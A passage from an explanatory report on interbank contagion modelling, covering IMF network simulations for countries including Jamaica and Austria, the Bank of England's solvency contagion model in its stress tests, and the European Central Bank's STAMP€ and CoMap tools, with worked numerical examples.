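None of the other nine systems brought down another in any version.

In the main results with loan losses only, the US failure brought down banking systems with 96% of the combined capital of all 18 countries, including the US. For the UK failure, the figure was 45%. The simulation also shows the order in which systems fail. Italy's default first brought down France. Those two then brought down Belgium, Germany and Switzerland, and the five together brought down Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands.

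Adding funding losses changed the results most for France, Germany and Spain. When only loan losses counted, their failures brought down no other system. But they were important lenders to other countries, and with funding losses included, each brought down 14. Espinosa-Vega and Solé suggest that this helps explain why so many earlier studies, which counted only loan losses, found little contagion. This is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on a 50% discount and a 35% funding gap that they assumed rather than estimated. The results also became less informative. The same 15 systems had failed by the end whether the UK, France, Germany, Italy or Spain failed first, and only Canada, Japan and the US survived, so a supervisor could not rank the five starting countries by the number of failures.

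The check with ultimate-risk data left the US and the UK at the top but changed the order below them substantially. Italy and Spain went from 14 failures to none, and Germany from 14 to one. The UK's position in the immediate-borrower data partly reflected London's role as a financial centre, because foreign banks' offices had a much bigger presence in the UK than British banks did.

Guarantees and credit derivatives added another uncertainty. A bank that has guaranteed a loan to France has to pay if France defaults, even if the bank has lent France nothing. The BIS had totals for these commitments but could not tell Espinosa-Vega and Solé whose default each one covered. When they assumed that the guarantees followed the same pattern as ordinary loans, some countries became safer. When they instead assumed that all the guarantees given by Belgium and Switzerland covered France, and all those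 given by the Netherlands covered Germany, France's failure brought down 11 other systems through loan losses and guarantees, compared with none before. They took this as an argument for collecting better data.

### Damage and vulnerability

A simulation like this gives supervisors two rankings of institutions, one by how much damage each institution's failure does to the others and one by how vulnerable each is to the others' failures.

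The number of failures is a crude measure of damage. When the simulation included only loan losses, Germany's default cost Swedish banks 96% of their capital but caused no failures. Espinosa-Vega and Solé therefore also reported the share of capital that each banking system lost. Germany's default cost Ireland 38% of its capital and Greece only 1.4%.

A system's vulnerability was measured by the number of simulations in which another system's failure caused it to fail. Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland were the most vulnerable, each failing in four of the 17. All three failed when the US, the UK or Italy did. Belgium also failed when the Netherlands did, Sweden when Finland did, and Switzerland when Japan did. With funding losses included, each of the three failed in seven simulations.

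IMF teams later replaced these counts with two indices, which include losses too small to make a bank fail. The contagion index is the loss that one bank's failure causes at the others, as a percentage of their capital. The vulnerability index is the average loss a bank suffers, as a percentage of its own capital, when each of the others fails in turn. Bricco and Xu give the example of 16 banks in Luxembourg, which the IMF assessed in 2017. The most damaging failure cost the other banks an average of less than 0.4% of their capital, and the most vulnerable bank lost an average of less than 1.2%. No chain of failures could start, because each bank had lent less to the other 15 combined than it had in capital.

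The simulation makes a bank fail without modelling a cause, so it does not measure how likely the failure is. Espinosa-Vega and Solé accept this and, in effect, treat the exercise as a way to rank links. They write that a high vulnerability score does not mean a crisis is imminent, and that the aim is to find the weakest points in the network so that supervisors can look at them more closely.

That answer works well for the damage ranking. A supervisor deciding which banks should hold extra capital, one of the uses Espinosa-Vega and Solé propose, needs to know whose failure would hurt others most, and can judge the likelihood of failure separately. The answer works less well for vulnerability, because counting simulations treats the failures of Finland's banks and America's banks as equally likely. The later index has the same problem, because it is a simple average over all possible first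 failures.

Milwood's *Contagion Risk in the Jamaican Financial System*, a 2014 Bank of Jamaica study, illustrates the difficulty. It applied the method to the country's deposit-taking institutions and largest securities dealers. Milwood based the funding gap on the 16.4% fall in interbank borrowing during late 2008, and took the 25% discount on asset sales from the central bank's collateral rules. In the simulations, no domestic institution's failure brought down more than one other, even when Milwood assumed that banks could replace none of their lost funding and had to sell assets at half price.

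Milwood then added foreign institutions, where Jamaican banks kept large deposits, and treated them all as a single borrower. In the simulation, their default caused four domestic institutions to fail using data for December 2012, and six using data for March and June 2013. But the foreign institutions were spread across the US, the UK, Canada and the Caribbean, and Milwood thought they were unlikely to default together. The result shows how large Jamaican banks' foreign deposits were relative to their capital, but it is a poor measure of how much danger the banks were in. The IMF used contagion analysis in its own assessment of Jamaica in 2018 and, according to Bricco and Xu, recommended new rules on large exposures.

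Milwood also suggested running the simulation after an economic shock had weakened every institution, as a stress test would.

### Austria in 2020

The IMF's two most recent assessments of Austria show how the method works with data on individual banks. The IMF's *Technical Note on Financial Stability Analysis, Stress Testing, and Interconnectedness* (2020) describes a system of almost 600 banks, many of them in cooperative groups. In one group, the Raiffeisen sector, small local banks own the larger banks above them and must keep a cash reserve at a central institution, which passes it on to members that run short.

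The IMF took the exposures from Austria's credit register, which covered loans, guarantees and commitments above €350,000. It set the loss given default at 50% for unsecured loans and 20% for secured ones, compared with 100% in the original paper. It kept the funding gap at 35% but lowered δ from 1 to 0.3. With these values, bank K in the earlier example would lose 2 on its unsecured loan and 2.1 on its funding, a total of 4.1 instead of 11. However, a bank now failed when its CET1 capital dropped below 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a stricter threshold than running out of capital.

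The IMF called a δ of 0.3 a 30% discount on asset sales. In the formula, however, a δ of 0.3 means that a bank sells assets with a book value of 1.3 to raise 1 of cash, which is a discount of 23%. A 30% discount would require a δ of about 0.43, so the error slightly understates contagion.

A much larger uncertainty came from the loans within the Raiffeisen sector. The register did not separate the members' cash reserves from ordinary loans to the central institution. The reserves are legally protected if the central institution fails, so its members would not lose them. The IMF therefore ran the simulation twice for the country's seven systemically important banks. It first left out all exposures within the sector, then included all of them:

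| Effect of one bank's failure | Without exposures inside the Raiffeisen sector | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, share of the system's capital lost | 1.2% | 41% |
| Median case, share of the system's capital lost | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The IMF described these as two extremes and said the true result lay somewhere between them. The range is too wide for a supervisor to judge whether the worst failure would be minor or catastrophic, but the results do help a supervisor decide which banks to examine. The median barely moved, so nearly all of the uncertainty concerned one or two banks, and the IMF pointed to the central institution of the Raiffeisen sector.

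Both versions also left out shareholdings. Elsewhere in the same assessment, the IMF warned that the ownership structure could spread losses in a crisis, because the small banks' stakes in the larger ones would fall in value. The simulation could not capture these losses, so even the 41% might have been too low.

The team also used a newer method, CoMap (contagion mapping), to study links with foreign banks. They found that the failure of a typical large Austrian bank would cost banks in the euro area 0.12% of their capital, and that failures in Italy or in central and eastern Europe would do negligible damage in Austria. The reporting rules exempted most exposures between affiliated banks, which partly explains the low figures.

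The IMF's most urgent recommendations, due within a year, were that the authorities watch more closely for losses spreading through the Raiffeisen sector's ownership structure and reassess how much capital the sector's central institution needed. Adding contagion and other second-round effects to the national stress tests had medium priority and a deadline of three to five years. The IMF also wanted the OeNB to repeat the network analysis with separate data on cash reserves, loans and shareholdings, and to monitor the links every quarter. It gave both low priority, although only better data could narrow the range between 1.2% and 41%.

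### Austria in 2026

For the next assessment, the IMF used CoMap for the domestic network as well. Its *Technical Note on Systemic Risk Analysis* (2026) describes a system that had shrunk to seven large banks and just over 300 smaller ones. CoMap keeps the two kinds of loss from Espinosa-Vega and Solé but replaces many of the fixed values with figures for each bank.

| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
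| Exposures | Credit register, amounts above €350,000 | Exposures between each pair of banks, December 2024 |
| Loss given default | 50% unsecured, 20% secured | Share of each exposure without collateral, with a lower value for small Raiffeisen banks; average 88% |
| Funding a bank cannot replace | 35% for every bank | Each bank's share of interbank funding due within 30 days; average 33% |
| Discount on asset sales | 30% | 35% |
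| Liquid assets | Not counted | Banks use these before selling anything else |

Counting only the funding due within 30 days addresses Bricco and Xu's complaint that the older method treats every loan as due at once. Letting banks use their liquid assets is also more realistic, since they can usually borrow against them from the central bank. If bank K had 7 of spare liquid assets, it could cover its funding gap without a loss. These changes made loan losses the more important channel in the Austrian simulations.

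The worst single failure now caused losses equal to the capital of the entire system, about four times the losses from the second-worst failure and ten times the average for the 20 most damaging banks. For the worst bank, a large part of the damage came from later rounds of failures. For most of the others, later rounds added little, so a supervisor could learn nearly as much by adding up each bank's direct debts to the rest.

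The average loss given default was much higher than in 2020, and the IMF had also changed the data and the model, so the increase from 41% to about 100% does not mean that Austrian banks had become more dangerous to one another. To follow the trend, a supervisor would have to run one version of the model on both years' data.

The IMF concluded that the system could absorb most of the simulated failures and that only a few large banks posed a contagion risk. The banks that could do the most damage had enough capital and liquid assets to withstand other failures, and the most vulnerable banks were too small to matter much to the system. A small bank's failure is therefore unlikely to cause a large bank to fail, but the results are less reassuring about the worst case, in which a single large bank fails for reasons of its own.

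The IMF ran two further versions of the simulation. The first removed the Raiffeisen sector's institutional protection scheme, a contract under which member banks rescue one another. With the scheme in place, small members generally lost less when other members failed, but this result largely followed from how the IMF modeled the scheme. It set the loss given default at 30% whenever a small member was the lender or the borrower, compared with 90% to 100% otherwise.

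But the scheme could also spread losses from a large member in trouble to smaller ones, because the members that pay for a rescue may have to sell assets to do so. This finding depends on assumptions too, including that the large banks pay more than their proportional share. The IMF added that limits on how much capital a member can give up, which it did not model, would reduce these losses in practice.

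The other version came closest to a stress test with a contagion module. Austrian banks do a lot of business in central, eastern and southeastern Europe. The IMF estimated what the seven most exposed banks might lose there on loans to companies and households, and subtracted €8.7 billion from their capital before simulating the first failure. The banks whose failures did the most damage became even more damaging, because many of the losses fell on them. Vulnerability changed little, because the banks that took the losses were generally not the vulnerable ones.

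By 2026 the Austrian authorities had acted on the main concern from 2020. The Raiffeisen sector had set up its national protection scheme in 2021, and regulators required it to run stress tests that allowed for losses spreading between members. The authorities also had a tool that simulates the failure of individual Raiffeisen banks and checks whether the scheme could cope. The IMF counted this recommendation as implemented. Its network analysis had also pointed to the Raiffeisen sector, but the IMF had other reasons to worry about the sector's ownership structure, so it is hard to say how much the network analysis contributed.

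Progress on the stress tests themselves was slower. The IMF rated its advice to include contagion and other second-round effects as only partially implemented. It credited the OeNB for starting to let balance sheets change during the tests, but listed no progress on contagion. In 2026 it asked the OeNB to include the protection schemes in its stress tests and contagion analysis within two years, and to add funding problems to the contagion analysis.

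The IMF had not fully linked its stress test to its network simulations either. In its severe recession scenario, the large banks' combined capital ratio fell from 17.5% to 12.5%, but none of the three network simulations started from the capital the banks had left.

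## The Bank of England's solvency contagion model in its annual tests

In 2016 the Bank of England began running a contagion module on the results of its annual stress test of the largest UK lenders. The module, described in *The decline of solvency contagion risk* (Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues, 2017), computes distress contagion, in which creditors mark down their claims on a weakened bank that has not failed.

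### Marking down a loan to a weakened bank

Take banks A, B and C again, with A's capital at 7. The scenario costs A 6, so A keeps 1 and survives, and a threshold module finds no second-round losses. Yet A has lost six-sevenths of its capital, and B has lent it 8. The simplest remedy is to let B mark down the loan in proportion to the capital A has lost. At a loss given default of 40%, B loses

8 × 6/7 × 0.4 = 2.7

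B's capital falls from 6 to 3.3, which makes B less creditworthy too. C therefore marks down its loan of 1 to A by 0.3 and its loan of 5 to B by 0.9. No bank has failed, but second-round losses come to about 4. In the earlier example, where A had capital of 5 and did fail, second-round losses under the threshold module were only 3.6 at the same loss given default, because B survived and the module counted no loss on C's loan to B.

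Researchers call this linear rule DebtRank. Its weakness is that it marks down creditors' claims by the same amount for the first unit of capital a bank loses as for the last. In practice, a well-capitalised bank that loses a tenth of its capital is hardly less likely to repay. Bardoscia and colleagues therefore base the markdown on an estimate of how likely the borrower is to default.

Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), who used the model for a later Bank of England paper, *Solvency distress contagion risk*, set out its ingredients. The value of a loan depends on the borrower's probability of default, which changes with its capital, and on a fixed recovery rate. As a formula, the value of a loan to bank *j* is

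face value × (1 − LGD × PD<sub>*j*</sub>(*E<sub>j</sub>*))

where *E<sub>j</sub>* is bank *j*'s capital, PD<sub>*j*</sub> its probability of default and LGD the loss given default. If default is impossible, the loan is worth its face value. If default is certain, it is worth only what creditors expect to recover.

The probability comes from an adapted version of Black and Cox's 1976 model of company debt. In the model, the bank's assets fluctuate at random, and the bank defaults if its capital falls below zero at any moment before the horizon, even if the assets would have recovered later. In a talk called *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Bardoscia (2019) gave the horizon as one year and said the team estimated the size of the fluctuations from share prices.

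"Capital" can mean shareholders' equity or the CET1 capital a bank has above its regulatory minimum. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson prefer the CET1 measure, because the authorities may take control of a bank that falls below the minimum.

A textbook version of the Black and Cox calculation shows what difference the curve makes. Leaving out interest, a bank with assets *A*, capital *E* and yearly volatility σ defaults within a year with probability

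PD = N((*b* + σ²/2)/σ) + e<sup>−*b*</sup> × N((*b* − σ²/2)/σ), where *b* = ln(1 − *E*/*A*)

Here N is the cumulative normal distribution, and *b* measures how far the assets can fall before the capital is gone. Suppose that bank A starts with assets of 100 and capital of 7, and that σ is 3%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The last two columns give B's loss on its loan of 8, at a loss given default of 40%:

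| A's loss | A's remaining capital | A's probability of default | B's loss, linear rule | B's loss, default-probability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 8% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 29% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0 | 100% | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The two rules nearly agree once A is close to failure, but after a loss of 2 the linear rule costs B more than four times as much. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson plotted the real curves for several large UK banks in 2015. The probability of default rose faster as capital fell, and the curve differed between banks. A well-capitalised banking system can therefore take quite a large shock before contagion becomes material, while a weak one amplifies even small shocks.

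The shape of the curve also determines whether spreading loans across more banks makes a system safer. If a failed bank owed a little to each of many creditors, each creditor loses a small part of its capital. Under the default-probability rule, these small losses barely raise the creditors' own probability of default, so the damage dies out. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson point out that creditors pass on the shock undiminished under the linear rule, and that spreading loans more widely then doesn't make the system safer when every bank has the same number of links.

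The basic threshold module fits the same formula, with a probability of default that stays at zero until a bank runs out of capital and then jumps to one. RAMSI's thresholds had a similar effect.

### Solving for every bank at once

Each bank's capital depends on what its loans to the others are worth, which depends on the others' capital:

*E<sub>i</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>* − *d<sub>i</sub>* + the sum of *x<sub>ij</sub>* × (1 − LGD × PD<sub>*j*</sub>(*E<sub>j</sub>*)) over all other banks *j*

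In this equation, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the value of bank *i*'s other assets after the scenario, *d<sub>i</sub>* is everything it owes and *x<sub>ij</sub>* is what it has lent to bank *j*. The computer starts with every interbank loan at face value and calculates each bank's capital. It then uses that capital to find each bank's probability of default, marks down the loans and recalculates the capital, repeating these steps until the numbers stop changing (a fixed point).

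In the three-bank example, the chain ends at C because nobody has lent to C. Suppose A had also lent 2 to C. Under the linear rule, C's loss of 1.3 leads A to mark down that loan by 0.25. A is now slightly weaker, so B and C mark down their loans to A again, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle adds less than the one before, and second-round losses settle at about 4.4 instead of 4.

The process must settle, because markdowns can only reduce capital, lower capital can only lead to further markdowns, and no loan can fall below its recovery value. But the equations may have more than one solution. For example, two banks that have lent heavily to each other might both look sound if each values the other's debt in full, and both look likely to fail if neither does. Starting with every loan at face value leads to the solution with the smallest losses.

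Marking down debts in advance adds to the losses in the network. In the example, 4 of capital disappears although no borrower has missed a payment, and the losses will reverse if A and B eventually repay in full. RAMSI used the Eisenberg and Noe method, in which banks simply settle their debts. Bardoscia noted that whatever one bank then fails to pay is exactly what the others fail to receive, so the network moves losses around without adding to them unless bankruptcy itself destroys value.

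Feinstein and Søjmark (2022), in *Endogenous distress contagion in a dynamic interbank model*, note that most earlier models of contagion over time kept every loan at full value until the borrower defaulted. Their model instead marks loans down using a formula of the same form as the one above. They prove that when all debts fall due on the same date, marking loans to market always makes the system look worse than keeping them at full value. They conclude that a system that still looks healthy after the markdowns can reasonably count as resilient. On that reasoning, a low figure from a distress model is more reassuring than one from a threshold model.

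Feinstein and Søjmark also identify a gap that works in the opposite direction. In the Bank of England's model, published in a journal as *Forward-looking solvency contagion* (2019), each bank's future depends only on its own capital today and its own outside assets. B's probability of default reflects today's markdown on its loan to A, but not the chance that A will fail in six months and cause B to fail too. The model also doesn't account for whether A and B hold similar assets and are likely to get into trouble at the same time.

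### Seven UK lenders, 2008 to 2015

Bardoscia and colleagues applied the model to real exposures between the seven lenders in the annual test: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, Royal Bank of Scotland, Santander UK and Standard Chartered. Together they accounted for about 80% of regulated banks' lending to the UK economy. The exposures included direct loans, holdings of one another's debt securities and claims on derivatives.

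For each year, the team ran a simplified stress test in which every bank lost the same share of its capital. Using 2008 data and a recovery rate of zero, they found that contagion could destroy as much capital as the initial shock. A bank's indirect losses, which reached it through other banks, could be about as large as the losses on its own claims. A supervisor looking only at each bank's direct exposures could have missed around half of these losses.

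By 2015 the contagion losses were negligible. The model assumes a recovery rate of zero, but creditors usually get something back, so the true losses would be even smaller. For the same reason, the 2008 figure is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

A change in the data does not explain the fall. The data up to 2013 covered only exposures larger than 10% of a bank's capital, while the data for 2014 and 2015 also included smaller ones, which should have increased measured contagion.

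To find out what had changed, the team took the banks' balance sheets from one period, replaced only the exposures with those of the next period, and ran the test again. Then they did the same with only the capital. Bardoscia and colleagues reported on the Bank's staff blog that rising capital and shrinking exposures together explained almost all of the fall. Which mattered more varied from year to year.

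Changes in the seven banks' capital increased contagion losses under this method in both 2009–10 and 2011–12, even though their total capital rose in one period and was roughly flat in the other. This was because of how the capital was distributed. Some banks had become weaker relative to the claims they held or the debts they owed, and this outweighed any improvement in the total.

The three-bank example can reproduce the effect. Suppose that every bank loses half its capital, and that the linear rule applies with a loss given default of 40%. With capital of 7, 6 and 4 at A, B and C, second-round losses are 3.33. If A instead has capital of 10 and B has 5, total capital rises from 17 to 19, and a supervisor who tracked only the total would conclude that the system was safer. But second-round losses rise to 3.44, because B's loss on its loan to A is now a larger share of B's capital, so C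 marks down its loan to B by more.

The study covers a closed group of seven UK lenders. The blog post opens with the failure of Lehman Brothers, which was not a UK lender and so would have had no column in the study's matrix. The annual test deals with borrowers outside the group separately. In 2017, for example, each bank had to assume that seven of its large counterparties defaulted, five of which had posted no collateral. The resulting losses counted as first-round losses because the scenario imposed the defaults.

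### The 2016 and 2017 tests

In 2015 the Bank of England published a framework for its stress tests, with an annual scenario for the usual risks of boom and bust and an exploratory scenario every other year. The framework included a plan to model how banks' troubles worsen one another. The solvency contagion model was the first result of that plan, and the Bank introduced it in *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2016).

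The 2016 scenario combined recessions in the UK and abroad with falling markets and large fines for past misconduct. The seven lenders lost £44 billion in two years, and their combined CET1 ratio dropped from 12.6% to 8.8%. The Bank judged that the losses its model attributed to contagion were a negligible addition. When staff ran the same model on data from the financial crisis, those losses were material.

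The Bank gave two reasons for the difference. Banks were doing much less unsecured lending to one another, partly because new liquidity rules discouraged it, and the value of a secured loan depends less on the borrower's health. Banks also had more capital, so a given loss raised their probability of default by less. Both reasons match what Bardoscia and colleagues found, as expected, since the model was the same.

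A year later, *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2017) reported that contagion risk among the seven lenders had increased, mainly because they were lending more to one another. The Bank still called the overall effect immaterial. Neither account of the model gave a figure, so outsiders could not tell how large the increase was.

Even so, the 2017 finding shows an advantage over RAMSI, whose contagion result of zero in 2011 did not show how close the banks were to its thresholds. A model without a threshold gives a small number instead of zero, so staff could see the number rise and find out why long before contagion became dangerous.

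The Bank also applied two new models in 2017:

- **Funding costs:** This model estimated how much more a bank would have to pay investors as its capital fell relative to its total exposures. Staff used it to check the banks' own forecasts of their long-term funding costs and found them consistent.
- **Fire sales:** This model, adapted from work by Cont and Schaanning, calculated how far one bank's sales would lower the value of securities that others also held. The banks had not planned any large sales in their submissions, so staff had nothing to feed into it and did not adjust the results.

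The fire-sale result depended on the banks' own plans, and banks that expect to cope have no reason to plan fire sales. Staff partly compensated by simulating some hypothetical sales. They also found that the securities the banks held in common were mostly easy to sell, which limits how far prices would fall.

The Bank presented its conclusions for the three channels separately. This may understate the danger, because interbank losses and fire sales compounded each other in RAMSI's prototype.

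The supervisors based their decisions in both years on first-round losses. In 2016 they found that Royal Bank of Scotland, Barclays and Standard Chartered had too little capital for the scenario. Royal Bank of Scotland revised its capital plan, and the other two were already taking steps. In 2017 no bank had to act. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee raised the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that it can increase or reduce for all banks, from 0.5% to 1% of their UK risk-weighted assets. It based this partly on the banks' losses on UK loans in the test.

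Concern about contagion had more influence on the pass mark. From 2016, the Bank held the most systemically important banks to a higher standard than the hurdle rate, because their failure would do more harm to others. That year Barclays met the hurdle rate but fell short of the higher standard. However, the Bank based the extra amount on the capital buffers these banks already had to build up under rules for global banks, and did not use the contagion model to set it.

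### Capital and the shape of the network

The scenarios were severe enough that they could in principle have caused contagion. In the 2017 test, the seven lenders' combined capital ratio fell from 13.4% to 8.3%, which used up more than half of their capital above the basic 4.5% minimum. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson examined shocks of about this size in simulated networks to see how much the pattern of lending matters.

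Each of their networks had 100 banks with a CET1 ratio of 13.3%. They generated 500 networks for every combination of four patterns and 17 density levels, or 34,000 in total. Then they either removed half of every bank's capital above the minimum or made three banks default. They counted only the later rounds of losses as contagion and excluded the first markdown on direct claims, so their definition is narrower than Bardoscia and colleagues'.

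Contagion was negligible when all banks lost 20% of their spare capital or less. When they lost half, contagion depended on how the banks were linked. If every bank had the same number of links, contagion was modest, and adding links made no difference. Losses were much larger in a core-periphery network, where a few big lenders deal with one another and with many small banks that have few other links. Real banking systems, including the UK's, most resemble this kind of network.

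Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson first simulated banks of equal size. When they then gave the banks capital and exposures based on UK data, contagion fell sharply. The UK's core banks had more capital relative to their interbank exposures than the small ones, so the banks best placed to spread losses were also best able to absorb them. This supports the policy of requiring extra capital from highly connected banks. It also suggests that a map of who lends to whom is of little use for judging risk without a measure of how much each bank can lose.

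They also tested whether a supervisor could skip the model and track simple measures of the network instead, such as the average number of links. Several of these measures predicted losses well in the networks of identical banks, but with realistic banks they did not reliably predict the damage from a system-wide shock. One simple measure was still useful with realistic banks: the more links a failed bank had, the more harm its failure did.

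The 2021 paper used UK data from the second half of 2013, when about 180 firms reported their 20 largest exposures for each type of product. Later collections covered far fewer banks or gave less detail. Supervisors therefore had a better contagion model than in 2013 but less complete data on the network.

### The 2024 framework and a newer model

In 2021 Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson still described the solvency contagion model as part of the Bank of England's stress testing. In 2024 the Bank replaced its 2015 stress testing framework with one that took effect in 2025. It now runs the full test of the largest banks every two years, with lighter exercises in between when they seem useful. The Bank explained that banks had much more capital than a decade earlier and that no stress test since 2016 had led it to ask any of them for a new capital plan.

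The new framework makes contagion models an optional part of the test. It lists "additional feedback and amplification channels", along with climate risks, among the possible subjects of supplementary analysis, which the Bank can choose to add to the main results. This is a more modest role than the Bank suggested in 2016, when it called its model a first step towards capturing system-wide dynamics in the test, even though academics it consulted had asked for more work of this kind. The Bank still wants its tests to show whether the banking system would amplify a shock, and the framework does not prevent staff from running the model.

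A solvency contagion model covers only one type of contagion. *The Physics of Financial Networks* (2021), a review of the research, distinguishes solvency contagion from liquidity contagion, in which banks cannot pay because others have not paid them, and from funding contagion, in which lenders withdraw. These types can reinforce one another.

Covi and Škrinjarić (2025), two Bank of England economists, model these effects together in *Measuring the stability of the banking system*. They simulate random shocks to UK banks' balance sheets, using detailed data from 2015 to 2024, and estimate how much capital and liquidity the banks could lose in bad outcomes. In their results, the average probability that a bank defaults within a year is 0.7%, and amplification accounts for about a third of that risk.

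That third covers all the amplification in the model, including the effects of balance-sheet limits and banks' reactions to stress, not just contagion through interbank loans. It is also an average share of the probability of default across many random shocks, whereas the 2016 and 2017 tests measured the capital that banks would lose in one scenario. The two results are compatible, because markdowns on interbank loans can be negligible while other kinds of amplification matter. A third of 0.7% is about 0.2 percentage points, so amplification made default noticeably more likely, but from a very low starting point.

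## The European Central Bank's tools, from interbank links to the whole financial system

Since 2011 the European Banking Authority (EBA) has run regular stress tests of the EU's largest banks, together with the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Systemic Risk Board. The banks calculate their own losses under common rules, including the assumption that their balance sheets keep the same size and composition throughout the scenario. This assumption makes the results easy to compare, but it excludes second-round losses from the way banks react. ECB staff have built a series of models to add these losses. The early ones traced unpaid loans between banks, and the latest covers banks, insurers and investment funds together.

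### STAMP€ and the missing exposures

*STAMP€: Stress-Test Analytics for Macroprudential Purposes in the euro area* (Dees, Henry and Martin, 2017) collects the models that ECB staff had built by then. In the foreword, Vítor Constâncio, then the ECB's vice-president, wrote that a financial system can collapse even when every institution in it looks safe.

The interbank module settles debts with the Eisenberg and Noe method, as RAMSI did, but works out each bank's payment *p<sub>i</sub>* from its capital:

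*p<sub>i</sub>* = min{*l<sub>i</sub>*, max(0, *c<sub>i</sub>* − *a<sub>i</sub>* + *l<sub>i</sub>* + *r<sub>i</sub>*)}

where *l<sub>i</sub>* is what bank *i* owes other banks, *a<sub>i</sub>* is what they owe it, *r<sub>i</sub>* is what they actually pay it and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the capital it has left after the scenario. Suppose a bank has capital of 4, owes 12 and should receive 10, but receives only 3. It can pay 4 − 10 + 12 + 3 = 9, so its creditors lose 3. Its own loss of 7 exceeded its capital by exactly that amount. A bank in this module therefore pays in full until its interbank losses use up its capital, and then passes on only the excess. The module is harsher on banks that fail because of the scenario itself, and assumes that they repay other banks nothing.

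The data from the EU-wide test gave each bank's total lending to banks in selected countries, but not which banks had lent to which. ECB staff filled the gap by simulating thousands of possible networks, whereas maximum entropy would have produced a single estimated matrix. They first drew up a "probability map" from published data on where banks did business. For example, if banks in one country had 30% of their exposures to France, a bank from that country had a 30% probability of lending to a French bank. Staff treated international and mainly domestic banks separately. They then drew networks at random from the map and ran the contagion calculation on each, which produced a range of losses.

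Dees and colleagues report a simulation for the 2016 EU-wide test in which any bank whose CET1 ratio fell below 6% defaulted on its debts to other banks. Banks in the simulation also sold securities to keep a constant ratio of assets to capital. This multiplies the effect of a loss, because a bank with assets of 20 times its capital has to shed about €20 of assets for every €1 of capital it loses. Even so, the median network lowered the banks' combined CET1 ratio by only 0.06 percentage points. One network in ten lowered it by 0.12 percentage points or more.

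Dees and colleagues considered these estimates highly conservative, because the module ignored the collateral that protects many interbank loans. But the range of results reflects only the uncertainty about which network to draw from one probability map. They acknowledge that the choice of map was arbitrary and affected the results, so a different map could have given a different range.

Staff also traced losses beyond the banking sector, using national totals for each sector. When banks lose capital, their shares fall in value, which causes losses for their shareholders and then for the shareholders' own shareholders. Investment funds and pension funds lost the most, up to about 10% of their financial assets. A tool that covered only loans between banks would have missed these losses.

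Real data on interbank exposures did exist, because banks had to report their large exposures to supervisors. ECB staff tried to build a network from the reports for the end of 2015. Some banks had not marked which of their borrowers were banks, many had left out the codes that identify each company, and different banks reported the same borrower under different names. Staff had to match the names carefully before they could link the banks.

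### CoMap and the large-exposure data

By 2019 the reports were good enough to use, and Covi, Gorpe and Kok built a method called CoMap on them. The IMF later applied it to Austria. The ECB version covered 199 banking groups, 90 of them from the euro area, with data from the third quarter of 2017. It tracked loans, shares, derivatives and off-balance-sheet commitments.

CoMap adds a second way to fail to Espinosa-Vega and Solé's simulation. When bank *i* loses more funding than its spare liquid assets can cover, it has to sell other assets with a book value of

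*q<sub>i</sub>* = max(0, lost funding − *γ<sub>i</sub>*) / (1 − *δ<sub>i</sub>*)

where *γ<sub>i</sub>* is its spare liquid assets and *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the discount on a quick sale. The bank becomes insolvent if its loan losses plus its losses on the sale exceed its capital above a set minimum. It becomes illiquid if it does not own enough assets to sell.

In the IMF example, bank K has capital of 10, has lent 4 to the failed bank J and cannot replace 7 of the funding it had from J. If K has 2 in spare liquid assets, it needs another 5 in cash. At a 30% discount, it must sell assets with a book value of 7.1 to raise that amount, and it loses 2.1 on the sale. If it also recovers none of its loan to J, its total loss is 6.1. If supervisors require K to keep capital of 5, it has only 5 to spare and becomes insolvent. If the assets it has left to sell have a book value of only 6, it can raise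 just 4.2 of the 5 it needs and also becomes illiquid, regardless of its capital.

Covi, Gorpe and Kok found tipping points at which the euro area's banks moved from low to high vulnerability. Where these points lay depended on the combination of the network's shape and the condition of individual banks, so a supervisor could not find them using only a map of exposures or only capital ratios.

Using the better data in the large-exposure reports, Covi, Montagna and Torri (2019) concluded in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* that the banks could be more vulnerable to contagion through long-term interbank loans than other studies had suggested.

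### The 2019 macroprudential stress test

*Macroprudential stress test of the euro area banking system* (Budnik, Balatti Mozzanica and colleagues, 2019) used the scenario from the 2018 EU-wide test but dropped the rule that balance sheets stay the same. Its model covered 91 banks and the economies of 19 countries. Banks in the model that fell short of their capital targets cut lending and dividends, as such banks had done in the past.

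When banks could react, they lost €35 billion more capital than under the fixed rule, but their capital ratios ended up higher on average because they had fewer loans to hold capital against. A supervisor who looked only at the ratios would have thought the reactions helpful and missed the harm to borrowers. When the team added a credit crunch, in which banks short of capital cut lending by more than they would in normal times, euro area GDP fell by a further 1.6%.

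The main model had no loans between banks, so the team ran CoMap on its results, quarter by quarter. This version of CoMap covered 2,830 banking groups worldwide and €2.4 trillion of exposures, each larger than 10% of the lender's eligible capital. Banks that fell short of their capital targets in the credit-crunch version defaulted on all their unsecured debts to other banks and withdrew any funding they had provided for less than 30 days.

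The paper gives two figures for how much further contagion lowered the CET1 ratio: 75 basis points by the end of 2020 in its summary, and an average of 175 basis points across all quarters in the section on contagion. The team calculated each quarter's effect separately, so both could be right if contagion was worse earlier in the scenario, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Smaller banks outside the test lost 130 basis points on average.

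Even the lower figure is more than ten times the median for 2016. The threshold for failure probably explains much of the gap. In 2019 a bank counted as distressed if it fell below the full capital target, which included the buffers that supervisors want banks to build up in good times and draw on in bad ones. In the scenario without the credit crunch, about half of the 91 banks missed this target. Fewer than 10% had trouble meeting the minimum requirements, and those banks held only 2.8% of the sample's assets. The contagion estimate therefore assumes that a bank stops paying its debts once it draws on its buffers. Investors might shun such a bank, but it could usually still pay.

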